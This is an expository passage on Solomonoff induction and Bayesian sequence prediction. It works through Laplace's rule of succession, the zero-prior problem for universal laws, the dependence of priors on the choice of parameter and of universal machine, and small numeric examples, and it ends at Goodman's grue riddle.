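# Bayesian and Solomonoff induction on sequence prediction: does a universal prior have hidden limits?

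## What the ideal learner is and what is claimed for it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It describes an ideal learner that receives a sequence of symbols one at a time and, before each one, assigns a probability to every symbol that might come next. The learner is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a set of weighted hypotheses about the source of the sequence and adjusts the weights as symbols arrive. Other Bayesian learners do the same with fewer hypotheses. Solomonoff's learner has a hypothesis for every way a computer program could generate the sequence, and it gives longer programs smaller initial weights.

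Ray Solomonoff proposed the theory in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. Some of its advocates hold that it solves the problem of induction, which is the problem of what justifies drawing conclusions about unseen cases from seen ones. Many philosophers and machine learning theorists hold that nothing could solve it in this way, because every learner has to assume something about the world before it can learn from it.

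### Predicting one bit at a time

The standard version of the task uses only two symbols, 0 and 1. Bits arrive one at a time, and a predictor is any rule that takes the string of bits so far and returns a probability for each possible next bit. The task does not assume that the bits are independent or that the source behaves the same way throughout. The learner's predictions have no effect on later bits.

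A learning problem needs at least two hypotheses. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses a pair of biased coins. Coin A gives a 1 with probability 2/3 and coin B with probability 1/3, and the learner does not know which coin produces the sequence. There is no initial reason to favor either coin, so each starts with a weight of 1/2. These starting weights are the *prior*. Suppose the first two bits are 11. Coin A gives that string a probability of 4/9 and coin B a probability of 1/9; these are the *likelihoods*. Multiplying each prior weight by its likelihood, and rescaling the results to add up to one, gives the *posterior*, which is 4/5 for A and 1/5 for B. To predict the next bit, the learner averages the two coins' predictions using the posterior weights. This weighted average, the *mixture*, gives a probability of 4/5 × 2/3 + 1/5 × 1/3 = 3/5 that the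 next bit is 1.

| Bits so far | Weight of coin A | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| 11 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| 111 | 8/9 | 17/27 (about 0.63) |
| 1110 | 4/5 | 3/5 |

The numbers in the last column can never pass 2/3, because none of the learner's hypotheses gives a 1 a higher probability than that. If the source is a two-headed coin that produces only ones, the learner becomes almost certain of coin A but still assigns a probability of at least 1/3 to a 0 every time. The prior matters too, at least early on. A learner that starts with a weight of 1/100 on coin A raises it to about 7.5% after three ones, while a learner that starts with equal weights reaches 89%.

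It is handy to apply the mixture to whole strings as well as to single bits. Write ν(x) for the probability that a hypothesis ν gives to a string x, and w(ν) for the prior weight of ν. The mixture, which Hutter writes as ξ, is then

ξ(x) = the sum, over all hypotheses ν, of w(ν) · ν(x).

The probability that a 1 follows the string x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added to the end. In the coin example, ξ(11) is 5/18 and ξ(111) is 1/6, so the probability of a third 1 is again 3/5. The ratio already includes the effect of updating, so there is no need to compute the posterior separately.

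### Dominance and log loss

Every term in that sum is zero or more, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x), for every string x and every hypothesis ν in the stock.

That one line is the whole proof of *dominance*, which means that the mixture gives a string at least the probability its best hypothesis gives it, multiplied by that hypothesis's prior weight. Nearly every result proved in favour of Bayesian sequence prediction follows from dominance.

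*Log loss* scores a prediction as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. A predictor that always gives probability one half has a loss of one bit each time. Giving the correct bit a probability of 0.99 results in a loss of about 0.014 bits, and giving it 0.01 results in about 6.6. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to the probability of the whole string, and logarithms turn products into sums, so ξ's total loss on a string x is −log₂ ξ(x).

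Taking logarithms of both sides of the dominance inequality shows that, on any string, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the hypothesis ν by at most −log₂ w(ν) bits. In the coin example, this limit is one bit. On the string 111, the mixture's total loss is 2.58 bits and coin A's is 1.75, a gap of 0.83, and the gap stays below one bit however many ones follow. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits over a sequence of any length.

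Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the same derivation and points out that the limit holds on each individual sequence, whatever produced it, without assuming that any of the hypotheses is true. But the limit only compares the mixture with the hypotheses it contains. When all of them predict badly, as both coins do on an endless run of ones, doing about as well as the best of them does not mean predicting well.

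The quality of a Bayesian learner depends on which hypotheses it has and how it weights them. Bayes' rule specifies how to update the weights, but not which hypotheses to include or what their initial weights (the prior) should be. Li and Vitanyi (1989), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, trace a "continuous bitter debate" over the prior back to the posthumous publication of Thomas Bayes's essay in 1763.

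### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's answer starts with a *universal machine*, a computer that can run every program. It can do any job that another machine can do, once it is given a description of that machine. Its programs are strings of bits, so each program has a length. These lengths depend on which universal machine one picks, and there are infinitely many to pick from.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, or K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print the object and stop. A string of a million ones has a small K because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. A hypothesis, expressed as a probability distribution, also has a K, which is the length of the shortest program that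 specifies the distribution.

K can be used to weight hypotheses. Hutter's account draws on two old maxims that favor different weightings. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, so every hypothesis should get some weight. William of Ockham is supposed to have advised keeping the simplest, so simpler hypotheses should get more. The weight 2^(−K(ν)) satisfies both, because it is never zero and it halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for ν.

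There are two reasons to choose this rule over others that also fall with length. The first is that its weights add up to one or less, as prior weights must. The machine that defines K accepts only programs of which none is the beginning of another, so it can tell where a program ends without an end marker. For any such set of programs, the quantities 2^(−length) add up to at most one, and each is the chance that a series of fair coin flips spells out that program. The second reason is Hutter's argument that no rival prior does much better. If a program of k bits can compute the rival, then for every hypothesis ν the penalty under the universal weights, which is K(ν) bits, exceeds the rival's penalty by at most about k bits. A rival could therefore gain a lot only if it takes a long program to compute, which may well be true of a prior that encodes somebody's detailed knowledge of a subject.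 In such cases Hutter recommends giving the knowledge to the learner as data, either on an extra input or in front of the sequence.

### Two definitions of M

The *Solomonoff prior*, which everyone writes as M, has two definitions that look quite unlike each other.

The first has no explicit list of hypotheses in it. Take a universal machine of a slightly different kind, one that reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits, possibly for ever, and never takes back a bit it has written. Feed it fair coin flips. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. To calculate it, look for the *minimal programs* for x, the shortest pieces of input after which the output begins with x. Coin flips start with a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and so

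M(x) = the sum, over all minimal programs for x, of 2^(−length of the program).

Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, illustrate the effect with a string of one hundred ones. If fair coin flips produce the string directly, its probability is 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), the same as for any other string of that length. If the coin flips are instead the machine's input, a short program can produce the string. Suppose, for illustration, that a 30-bit program prints ones forever. Then M gives the string a probability of at least 2^(−30), about one in a billion, which is at least 2^70 times its probability under direct coin flips. Regular strings gain probability at the expense of irregular ones, because many irregular strings have no program much shorter than themselves.

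The second definition is a Bayesian mixture like the one over two coins, but over a far larger set of distributions. The natural choice would be all *computable* probability distributions, meaning those whose values some program can calculate to any accuracy and always finish. Solomonoff considered that mixture, but no program can list exactly these distributions, because it would have to determine whether each candidate always finishes. Levin therefore enlarged the set to include every *semi-computable semimeasure*, which made it listable. "Semi-computable" means that some program produces increasing estimates that approach the right value from below, but gives no bound on the remaining error. "Semimeasure" means that the probabilities may add up to less than one. The mixture gives each semimeasure ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), and it is itself a semi-computable semimeasure, so it belongs to the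 set it mixes.

The two definitions of M agree up to a constant factor because each dominates the other. The coin-flip version is a semi-computable semimeasure, so it is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, and the mixture therefore gives every string at least a fixed fraction of what the coin-flip version gives it. In the other direction, every semi-computable semimeasure describes the output of some machine that runs on coin flips. The universal machine can imitate that machine after reading a code for it, and coin flips produce an n-bit code with probability 2^(−n). The coin-flip version therefore gives every string at least 2^(−n) times what that semimeasure gives it. The mixture is itself a semi-computable semimeasure, so the coin-flip version dominates it too.

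Hence the two priors differ by at most a constant factor, the same for all strings, and their total log losses by at most a constant number of bits. But two priors can stay within a factor of a thousand of each other on every string and still give different predictions for the next bit at a given moment, which is one way the choice of machine matters.

M's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than one because some programs stop printing. A program may print x and then halt, or loop forever without printing another bit. Such a program adds to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1). Suppose M(x) is 0.010, M(x0) is 0.002 and M(x1) is 0.006. The predictions are then 0.2 for a 0 and 0.6 for a 1, and the missing 0.2 comes from programs that print nothing after x. *Normalising* rescales the two predictions so that they add up to one, here to 0.25 and 0.75. It never lowers the probability of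 a string, so it preserves dominance.

The normalised values, however, are no longer semi-computable. A program can still produce estimates that converge to the right value, but they may move up and down on the way, so a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one. Without normalisation, it is unclear what the missing probability means. Some researchers have interpreted it as the chance that the sequence, or the world, ends. Sterkenburg finds this odd because the theory is supposed to handle anything that can be written as a string of bits, and that could include the ending. He thinks semimeasures are in the theory mainly because the mathematics requires them.

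### One prior for every problem, or none

For any computable source μ, dominance gives M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x), where c depends on the machine but not on x. M's total log loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor that knew μ from the start by at most K(μ) bits plus a constant. Solomonoff later used the same inequality to bound the learner's total prediction error.

Solomonoff wrote in 1964 that "almost all, if not all" problems of induction can be expressed as extending a very long sequence of symbols. If that is right, a prior that copes with all sequences copes with all induction. Li and Vitanyi say that when the correct prior for a problem is unknown but computable, the universal prior can replace it with roughly equal results. Hutter sought a single theory "applicable to all inductive inference problems". *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011)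 compares M with the axioms of set theory, within which mathematicians can formulate all of mathematics. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality, says the mixture contains an exact copy of the reader trying to predict the same bits, with a very low weight because people are complicated. The ideal learner therefore makes only a bounded amount of error relative to the reader, or to any other computable predictor.

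None of them presents the theory as free of problems. The drawbacks Hutter lists include the prediction of short sequences, the machine-dependent constants in all the results, and the fact that no program can compute M.

The opposing view is what Sterkenburg, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Simon Huttegger, calls the Bayesian establishment view. It descends from Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. It holds that rationality requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another and properly updated, but doesn't constrain where they start. On this view, a prior expresses assumptions about the world that suit some circumstances and not others, and nothing justifies them absolutely. The parallel doctrine in machine learning, known as "no free lunch", is that a learning method succeeds on some problems only because of built-in biases that make it fail on others.

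The simplest no-free-lunch argument assumes that every binary sequence of a given length is equally probable. After any beginning, exactly half of the possible continuations start with a 1, so no method of guessing the next bit beats any other on average. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that this equal weighting is an absurd model of the world. Someone who has seen only black ravens does not think the next one is just as likely to be white. Hutter adds that his theory also begins with a uniform distribution, but over programs, which the universal machine turns into a distribution over sequences that favours structure.

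That reply removes the equal weighting over sequences, but not all assumptions. Rathmanner and Hutter explicitly assume "some structure in the environment" and leave open which kind. The opposing argument is also limited because, as Sterkenburg notes, an exact no-free-lunch theorem has to specify a learning problem and a standard of success, and there are free lunches if the standard is weak enough. Both sides accept that the learner starts with some assumption, but they disagree about whether "some program generates this" is so weak that it no longer counts as a restriction.

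Part of the dispute arises because "universal" has two meanings. It can mean *reliable*, in that the learner's predictions converge, with probability one, to the true probabilities if a computable process generates the sequence. This requires assuming that nature is computable in that sense. Sterkenburg treats this as a very general inductive assumption, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature need not share the limits of statisticians. "Universal" can also mean *optimal*, in that the learner does nearly as well as every computable rival on any sequence. This restricts only the rival methods, which is easier to accept because any method that people could follow step by step is presumably computable. The guarantee is also weaker, because all the rivals may do badly on some sequences. An advocate can respond to objections to the first meaning by falling back on the second,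 but must then explain how a learner that is not itself computable can count as a method.

Sterkenburg also questions the role of the preference for simplicity. Replacing the fair coin flips in the first definition of M with any of a wide range of other computable random sources gives exactly the same family of universal priors. Under most of those sources, there is no general rule that shorter programs get more weight. The guarantees still hold because they depend on dominance, and he concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor contributes to them. An advocate can answer that brevity determines which hypotheses get large weights, and so how many bits the learner loses before it predicts well. This answer works only if there is a good reason to prefer one universal machine to another.

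### Where a limit could hide

The two-coin learner cannot give a 1 a probability above 2/3, and its list of hypotheses makes the reason obvious. The theorems about M are true, but its list is infinite, so a restriction would be much harder to spot. For this dispute, a limit is hidden if a condition that the word "universal" doesn't convey makes the learner predict badly, late or not at all, while every theorem about it still holds. There are five places to look for such a limit.

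- **The hypothesis class.** M gives weight to sources that a program can at least approximate from below. It has no separate hypothesis for any other source.
- **The machine.** A pattern with a short program on one universal machine can have a long one on another, and the early predictions shift accordingly.
- **The type of guarantee.** A limit on total error does not say when the errors occur, and a result that holds with probability one allows for exceptional sequences.
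- **The computing power.** No program can carry out the ideal learner's calculations, so whatever anyone actually runs is a different learner, and the theorems about M need not apply to it.
- **The form of the task.** The guarantees are for a spectator who predicts the next symbol. Someone who wants to know what produced the symbols, or whose choices decide which symbols come, is asking for something else.

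## A run of ones under Laplace's rule

The obvious way to improve the two-coin learner is to let it consider coins of every possible bias. Thomas Bayes analysed this larger model in his posthumous essay. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the model to derive the *rule of succession*, the oldest Bayesian formula for the probability that a repeated event will happen again.

Each hypothesis is now a number θ between 0 and 1, the probability that the coin gives a 1 on any toss. There are too many values of θ for each to have its own weight, so the prior spreads the weight over the whole interval. A *uniform* prior spreads it evenly, so the values between 0.3 and 0.4 together have a tenth of the total.

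A coin with bias θ gives a run of ones in the first n bits a probability of θⁿ. The mixture gives that run the average of θⁿ over all biases, which is 1/(n+1). We can get the same result without calculus by drawing θ uniformly between 0 and 1, then simulating each toss by drawing another number the same way and writing a 1 if it is smaller than θ. All n tosses come out as ones exactly when θ is the largest of the n+1 numbers, which has probability 1/(n+1) because each number is equally likely to be the largest.

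By the same argument, a run of n+1 ones has a probability of 1/(n+2). Dividing this by 1/(n+1) gives the probability that another 1 follows n ones:

(n+1)/(n+2).

After a string of n bits that contains s ones, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (s+1)/(n+2) that the next bit is 1. For a run of ones, this probability is 1/2 before any data, 2/3 after a single 1, 4/5 after three and 11/12 after ten.

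Laplace's own example, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), was the sunrise. He puts the beginning of history 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, back. With a sunrise on each of those days, the odds are 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow, and the probability that it will not is 1/1,826,215. The example was already familiar, as Zabell (1989) explains in *The Rule of Succession*. David Hume had written in 1739 that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would look ridiculous. Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay, replied by imagining a person newly arrived in the world whose only evidence is the sunrises.

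Laplace's rule is for a learner that knows only the count, and it goes wrong when people apply it to cases where they know more. For example, it gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year and an eighty-year-old an 81/82 chance. This was one objection to Laplace's sunrise calculation, which many later writers mocked. But Laplace wrote in his next sentence that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what makes the sun rise.

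### Ten more ones, and ones forever

The rule looks less reasonable further ahead. The probability that k more ones follow the first n is 1/(n+k+1) divided by 1/(n+1), or

(n+1)/(n+k+1).

After ten ones, the learner assigns a probability of 11/12 to the next symbol being 1, but only 11/21 to the next ten all being 1, and exactly 1/2 to the next eleven all being 1. For Laplace's sunrise example, Zabell calculates a probability of about 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for another 4,000 years.

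For any n, the probability falls towards zero as k grows. After a million ones, the rule therefore gives a probability close to 1 that the next bit is a 1, but a probability of exactly 1 that a 0 will eventually appear.

This happens because the uniform prior gives zero weight to θ = 1, the only value for which the coin is sure to give ones forever. The prior weights each part of the interval by its length, and a single point has no length. Updating only multiplies weights, so a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data. This *zero-prior problem* affects every prior that spreads its weight smoothly over the interval.

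The problem matters for science because many laws say that something holds in every case. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) illustrates the problem with Goldbach's conjecture, which says every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without an exception. Laplace's rule makes it almost certain that the next even number will also be a sum of two primes, but it still gives the conjecture a probability of zero.

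Limiting the number of cases to a finite number helps little, as the philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918. Take an urn with N balls, each black or white, and assume that every possible number of black balls is equally likely. After n draws without replacement, all black, the next ball is black with probability (n+1)/(n+2), exactly as in Laplace's rule. The probability that all N balls are black is (n+1)/(N+1). Rathmanner and Hutter apply this to a population of a million ravens. After a thousand observations, all of black ravens, the probability that all ravens are black is about 0.1%, far lower than people would judge it to be.

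Zabell traces the low figure to the assumption that all N+1 possible numbers of black balls are equally likely. This gives "all black" a prior probability of 1/(N+1), or about one in a million for a million ravens, so the hypothesis needs a great deal of evidence.

Some defenders of the rule accepted the result. Augustus De Morgan, Laplace's main advocate in England, wrote in 1838 that no finite experience can give any probability to the claim that the future will match the past for all time. But as Zabell points out, giving that claim no prior weight means being certain from the start that it is false, which is not a neutral position.

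### Giving the law a weight of its own

According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys responded to Broad's result by giving the general law its own prior probability. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this idea into a rule for predicting the next case.

In the simplest version, half the prior weight goes to "always 1" and the other half is spread uniformly over the biases, as before. After n ones, the law has a likelihood of 1 and the uniform half has a likelihood of 1/(n+1). The two started equal, so the posterior probability of the law is

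1 / (1 + 1/(n+1)) = (n+1)/(n+2).

This is the same fraction as in Laplace's rule, but it is now the probability that the ones never stop. The next bit can be a 0 only if the law is false, which has probability 1/(n+2), and the unknown coin then gives a 0, which also has probability 1/(n+2). The probability of a 0 next is therefore 1/(n+2)². After ten ones it is 1/144, compared with 1/12 under the uniform prior.

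| Ones so far | Next bit is 0, uniform prior | Next ten all ones, uniform prior | Next bit is 0, half on the law | Next ten all ones, half on the law | Ones forever, half on the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/11 | 1/4 | 6/11 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/9 | 13/18 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 2/7 | 1/25 | 6/7 | 4/5 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 11/21 | 1/144 | 121/126 | 11/12 |

Under the uniform prior, the total log loss on a run of n ones is log₂(n+1) bits, which grows without limit. It is about 3.5 bits after ten ones and 20.8 after Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises. With half the prior weight on the all-ones law, dominance keeps the total loss below one bit however long the run lasts.

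*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) notes that any other weight between 0 and 1 leads to the same kind of behaviour as a weight of a half. A skeptic who gives the law a prior probability of one in a thousand thinks it only about 1% likely after ten ones, but reaches even odds after 998 ones.

The choice of which laws get special weight matters more. A prior that gives special weight only to "always 1" favours that law over "always 0" without any reason from the data. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes how Jeffreys set aside weight for both extremes. Wagenmakers and colleagues work out a version in which the two laws equally share the half of the prior reserved for special laws. After ten ones, the probability that the next digit is 0 is then 1/78, compared with 1/144 when "always 1" gets that whole half.

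A single 0 permanently rules out "always 1". Hutter shows that the predictions then become exactly those of the uniform prior. For instance, after ten ones and a 0, the next bit is a 1 with probability 11/13.

Other values of θ are also candidates for a positive weight of their own, such as 1/2 for a fair coin and 1/6 for one face of a fair die. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that even 1/π is a reasonable value, and that it's hard to say where the list should stop. The list cannot include every number from 0 to 1, because there are too many for all of them to have positive weights that add up to one. They propose including every number that a program can compute, with more weight on those with shorter programs. Solomonoff's learner needs no separate fix for the run of ones, because a program that prints ones forever has a positive weight from the start.

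### Laws that hold only approximately

Perhaps the repair is unnecessary because scientists don't need a law to hold without exception, and "at least 99% of ravens are black" is good enough. Under the uniform prior, this *soft* hypothesis starts with a probability of 1%, which rises to about 64% after 100 black ravens and passes 99.99% after 1,000. The same approach works for any threshold below 100%, though a stricter threshold needs more ravens.

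Hutter calls this approach "not unreasonable" but unattractive, and his later treatise with Rathmanner explains why. The approach still leaves open what probability the learner should give the sentence "all ravens are black." If the probability is zero, the learner is certain that there are exceptions, which was the original complaint. If the learner gives the sentence no probability at all, it cannot reason about a large part of what scientists say.

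Asking about a soft hypothesis does not change the prior, so it does not change any prediction. After ten ones, the probability that the next ten are all ones is still 11/21. Anyone who finds that too low has to change the prior.

A defender of soft laws can avoid singling out θ = 1 by using a smooth prior that leans towards high values of θ, as Wagenmakers and colleagues consider. After ten ones, a prior density proportional to θ⁹ gives a probability of 2/3 that the next ten are also ones. This may be enough for someone who only predicts the next few cases. But "ones forever" still has a probability of zero, and the learner still expects a 0 at some point, so the soft approach does not explain how evidence could support a law.

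### The choice of what to be uniform over

No prior can be uniform over both θ and √θ, so a uniform prior expresses ignorance about the coin only relative to a choice of parameter. Hutter uses this pair to show the problem. Suppose a 1 means that two independent switches of the same type have both worked. If each works with probability √θ, spreading the prior evenly over √θ seems just as natural. The first bit is then a 1 with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2, and after ten ones the next bit is a 1 with probability 21/23 instead of 11/12.

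Sorting the outcomes differently has a similar effect. An observer who records ravens as black or not black, with a uniform prior, gives the first raven a 1/2 probability of being black. An observer who records them as black, white or coloured, with a uniform prior over all possible mixes of the three, starts with 1/3. After seeing the same ten black ravens, the two observers give the next one probabilities of 11/12 and 11/13 of being black. Their predictions differ only because the second observer splits the ravens that aren't black into two categories.

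Bayes may have anticipated some of this. Price reported, in a passage Zabell quotes, that Bayes came to suspect that not everyone would find his postulate reasonable.

Jeffreys later found a prior that gives the same answer after any smooth rescaling of θ. It puts extra weight near 0 and 1, and after ten ones it gives a further one a probability of 21/22. It still depends on how the outcomes are grouped. Hutter shows that only one prior in the standard family for such problems treats all colours alike under every grouping, and that this prior gives black a probability of 1 after a single black raven. Statisticians have since proposed many other default priors, and *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) finds no general agreement on which, if any, is right.

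These differences shrink as the run gets longer. After a thousand ones, all the usable priors here give another 1 a probability close to one. They disagree most when there is little data, which is also when predictions depend most on the prior.

### The same rule on 010101...

Now give Laplace's rule the sequence 010101... and let it predict each bit.

| Bits so far | Next bit in the sequence | Probability the rule gives it |
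| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01010 | 1 | 3/7 |

After every complete pair, the counts are equal and the prediction returns to 1/2. After every extra 0, zeros are ahead by one, so the rule gives another 0 a slightly higher probability than a 1, but the next bit is 1. The rule therefore never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. An opponent would produce this same sequence by always choosing the bit with the lower predicted probability, and choosing 0 in a tie.

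On the first 20 symbols of the alternating sequence 0101..., Laplace's rule loses 21.9 bits, more than the 20 bits lost by a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol. On 20 ones it loses only 4.4 bits, even though "repeat 01" is hardly a more complicated instruction than "repeat 1".

Neither more data nor a better prior over θ will help. A coin of fixed bias gives the same probability to all strings of the same length with the same number of ones, so any mixture of such coins does too. The learner therefore gives 0101 and 0011 equal probability and has no hypothesis under which the last bit affects the next. The philosopher John Norton points out that Laplace's sunrise calculation also assumed that sunrises were independent events. The special weight on "always 1" and "always 0" does not help either, because the first two bits eliminate both laws.

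Statisticians call a sequence *exchangeable* for a learner if the learner assigns every reordering of it the same probability. Bruno de Finetti proved around 1931 that any learner that treats an infinite sequence of bits this way predicts like a mixture of coins. Zabell regards the theorem as a solution to Hume's problem, because a learner that judges past and future cases exchangeable must, with enough data, expect the future frequency to match the past one. On 010101... that expectation is correct, since half of the past bits and half of the future bits are ones. The learner still cannot predict the next bit, because it was wrong to judge the sequence exchangeable.

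To do better, the learner needs different hypotheses. One simple change is to keep two copies of Laplace's rule, one for bits that follow a 0 and one for bits that follow a 1. The alternating sequence then splits into two unbroken runs. After ten complete pairs, the first copy has counted ten ones and no zeros, so after the next 0 it assigns a probability of 11/12 to a 1.

But this learner fails on 00110011..., where a 0 is followed equally often by a 0 or a 1. A learner that remembers the last two bits can predict that sequence but fails on 000111000111.... Any learner with a fixed memory length fails on some longer repeating block, whereas a program can store a block of any length and print it repeatedly.

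## A pattern seen only a few times

Solomonoff's learner can learn 010101..., which Laplace's rule cannot. But how soon does it give a high probability to the pattern continuing? After seeing only 01010101, most people would expect a 0 next. Nobody can compute the exact probability M gives to that 0, so it helps to start with a learner that has just two hypotheses.

### Eight symbols and two hypotheses

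The hypotheses are "repeat 01" and a fair coin. Suppose the program for the pattern is six bits long and the program for the coin, which only copies random input to the output, is one bit long. The prior weights are then 2^(−6) = 1/64 and 2^(−1) = 1/2. They add up to less than one, but only their ratio affects the predictions.

A symbol that fits the pattern leaves the pattern's weight unchanged, because the pattern assigned it a probability of 1. The coin assigned it 1/2, so the coin's weight halves. After eight symbols the pattern still has a weight of 1/64 and the coin has 1/512, so the pattern is eight times as probable as the coin. The learner's probability that the next symbol is 0 is therefore 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, or about 0.94.

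| Symbols so far | Odds, pattern to coin | Probability that the pattern continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 32 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1 to 8 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 8 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 32 to 1 | 0.98 |

The odds are even after five symbols because the pattern's program is five bits longer than the coin's. If the pattern's program is d bits longer, the odds in its favour after n matching symbols are 2^(n−d) to one. Once n exceeds d, the pattern is the more likely explanation, and each further matching symbol roughly halves the probability of a break.

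Laplace's rule learns much more slowly than the toy learner, even on the unbroken runs that suit it. After 20 ones, it still assigns a probability of 1/22 to a 0, while the toy learner, after 20 alternating symbols, assigns about 1/65,000 to a break in the pattern. The toy learner's total log loss on the alternating sequence is at most 5.05 bits, however long the sequence gets. Laplace's rule loses more than four times that on the first 20 symbols of the same sequence.

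The number of observations the learner needs also depends on the rival hypotheses. Each symbol that fits the pattern gives one bit of evidence against the coin, but only about 0.15 bits against a hypothesis on which each symbol differs from the previous one with probability 0.9. Making up a five-bit difference against that hypothesis takes about 33 symbols. The delay does little harm, because the hypothesis also gives the pattern's next symbol a probability of 0.9. A rival that has fitted every symbol so far but predicts a different one next is a much bigger problem.

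### A rival that fits just as well

A third hypothesis, the rival, is the sequence 01010101 10101010..., which alternates for eight symbols, repeats the 1, and then goes on alternating. Its program has to specify where the break occurs, so we assume it is ten bits long. After 01010101, the weights of the pattern, the rival and the coin are in the ratio 16 : 1 : 2. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is 1 under the pattern, 0 under the rival and 1/2 under the coin. The weighted average is (16 + 1)/19 = 17/19, or about 0.89.

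Program lengths depend on the universal machine. On another machine these two lengths may be swapped, with six bits for the rival and ten for the pattern. The ratio is then 1 : 16 : 2, and the probability of a 0 falls to 2/19. The table compares the two learners on a sequence that keeps alternating.

| Symbols so far | Pattern continues, shorter program for the pattern | Pattern continues, shorter program for the rival |
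| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.996 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.9998 | 0.996 |

The two learners make identical predictions through the eighth symbol, because the pattern and the rival agree until then. Their records at that point give no reason to trust one more than the other. The ninth symbol eliminates the rival, and the learner that favoured it soon recovers.

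Dominance limits the extra loss but doesn't eliminate it. The pattern's weight is sixteen times smaller on the machine that favours the rival, so the learner using that machine has a total log loss of 9.05 bits instead of 5.05. About three of the four extra bits come from the ninth symbol.

### Any continuation on some machine

The swap also works outside the toy example. Sterkenburg explains that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of weights for the hypotheses in the mixture. One can also directly build a machine that predicts whatever one likes.

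Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, uses the example of a string of a million coin flips. On an ordinary universal machine, the string almost certainly has no short program, and its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints this string if its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, it discards the 1 and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, because it can do everything the ordinary one can with one extra bit of input. But on the second machine, the string has a probability of more than 1/2.

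The same construction works for 01010101. Suppose an ordinary universal machine U gives this string a probability of 1/32. We can then build a machine V that prints the rival sequence if its input starts with 0, and runs the rest of the input on U if it starts with 1. V gives 01010101 a probability of 1/2 + 1/64 = 33/64, and the rival sequence contributes at least 32/64 to that total. A learner based on V therefore assigns a probability of at least 32/33 to a 1 coming next.

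If a 0 comes instead, the built-in sequence is ruled out. From then on, V gives every string half the probability that U gives it. Each prediction is a ratio of two of these probabilities, so the halves cancel and the two learners make the same predictions for every later symbol. V's total log loss on the alternating sequence is one bit more than U's. V loses very little on the first eight symbols, which its built-in sequence matches, and then more than five bits on the ninth.

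The same construction works for any short string and any finite continuation. Rathmanner and Hutter accept the general result that one can choose a universal machine that predicts the given continuation. Hutter writes that predictions "can be arbitrary" for sequences shorter than a typical compiler, the program that translates one machine's programs into another's.

The *invariance theorem* is the usual answer to worries about the choice of machine. For any two universal machines, there is a constant c such that the Kolmogorov complexities of every string on the two machines differ by less than c. This is because one machine can run the other's programs after reading a translator of fixed length, so the shortest program for a string on the first machine is longer than the shortest on the second by at most the translator's length. The same argument works in the other direction.

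If we choose two machines first and then let the string grow, c becomes negligible relative to the string's length, so the average log loss per symbol under one machine's prior approaches the average under the other's. But if we choose the string first, we can still choose any machines. Sterkenburg points out that the ratio between the probabilities two Solomonoff priors assign to a given string "can be literally anything". *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper about measuring the complexity of short sequences, calls the dependence on the machine a fundamental problem for such sequences, because for any one of them, some machine makes its complexity minimal.

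Every Solomonoff learner eventually predicts that 0101... will continue, but no fixed number of repetitions is enough for all of them. For any number of repetitions, some machine makes its learner predict a break right after them.

### Green, grue and gruesome machines

The rival sequence is a binary version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", published in 1955. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman defined a thing as *grue* if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has also been grue, so the claim that all emeralds are grue fits the evidence equally well, but it implies that the next emerald will be blue.

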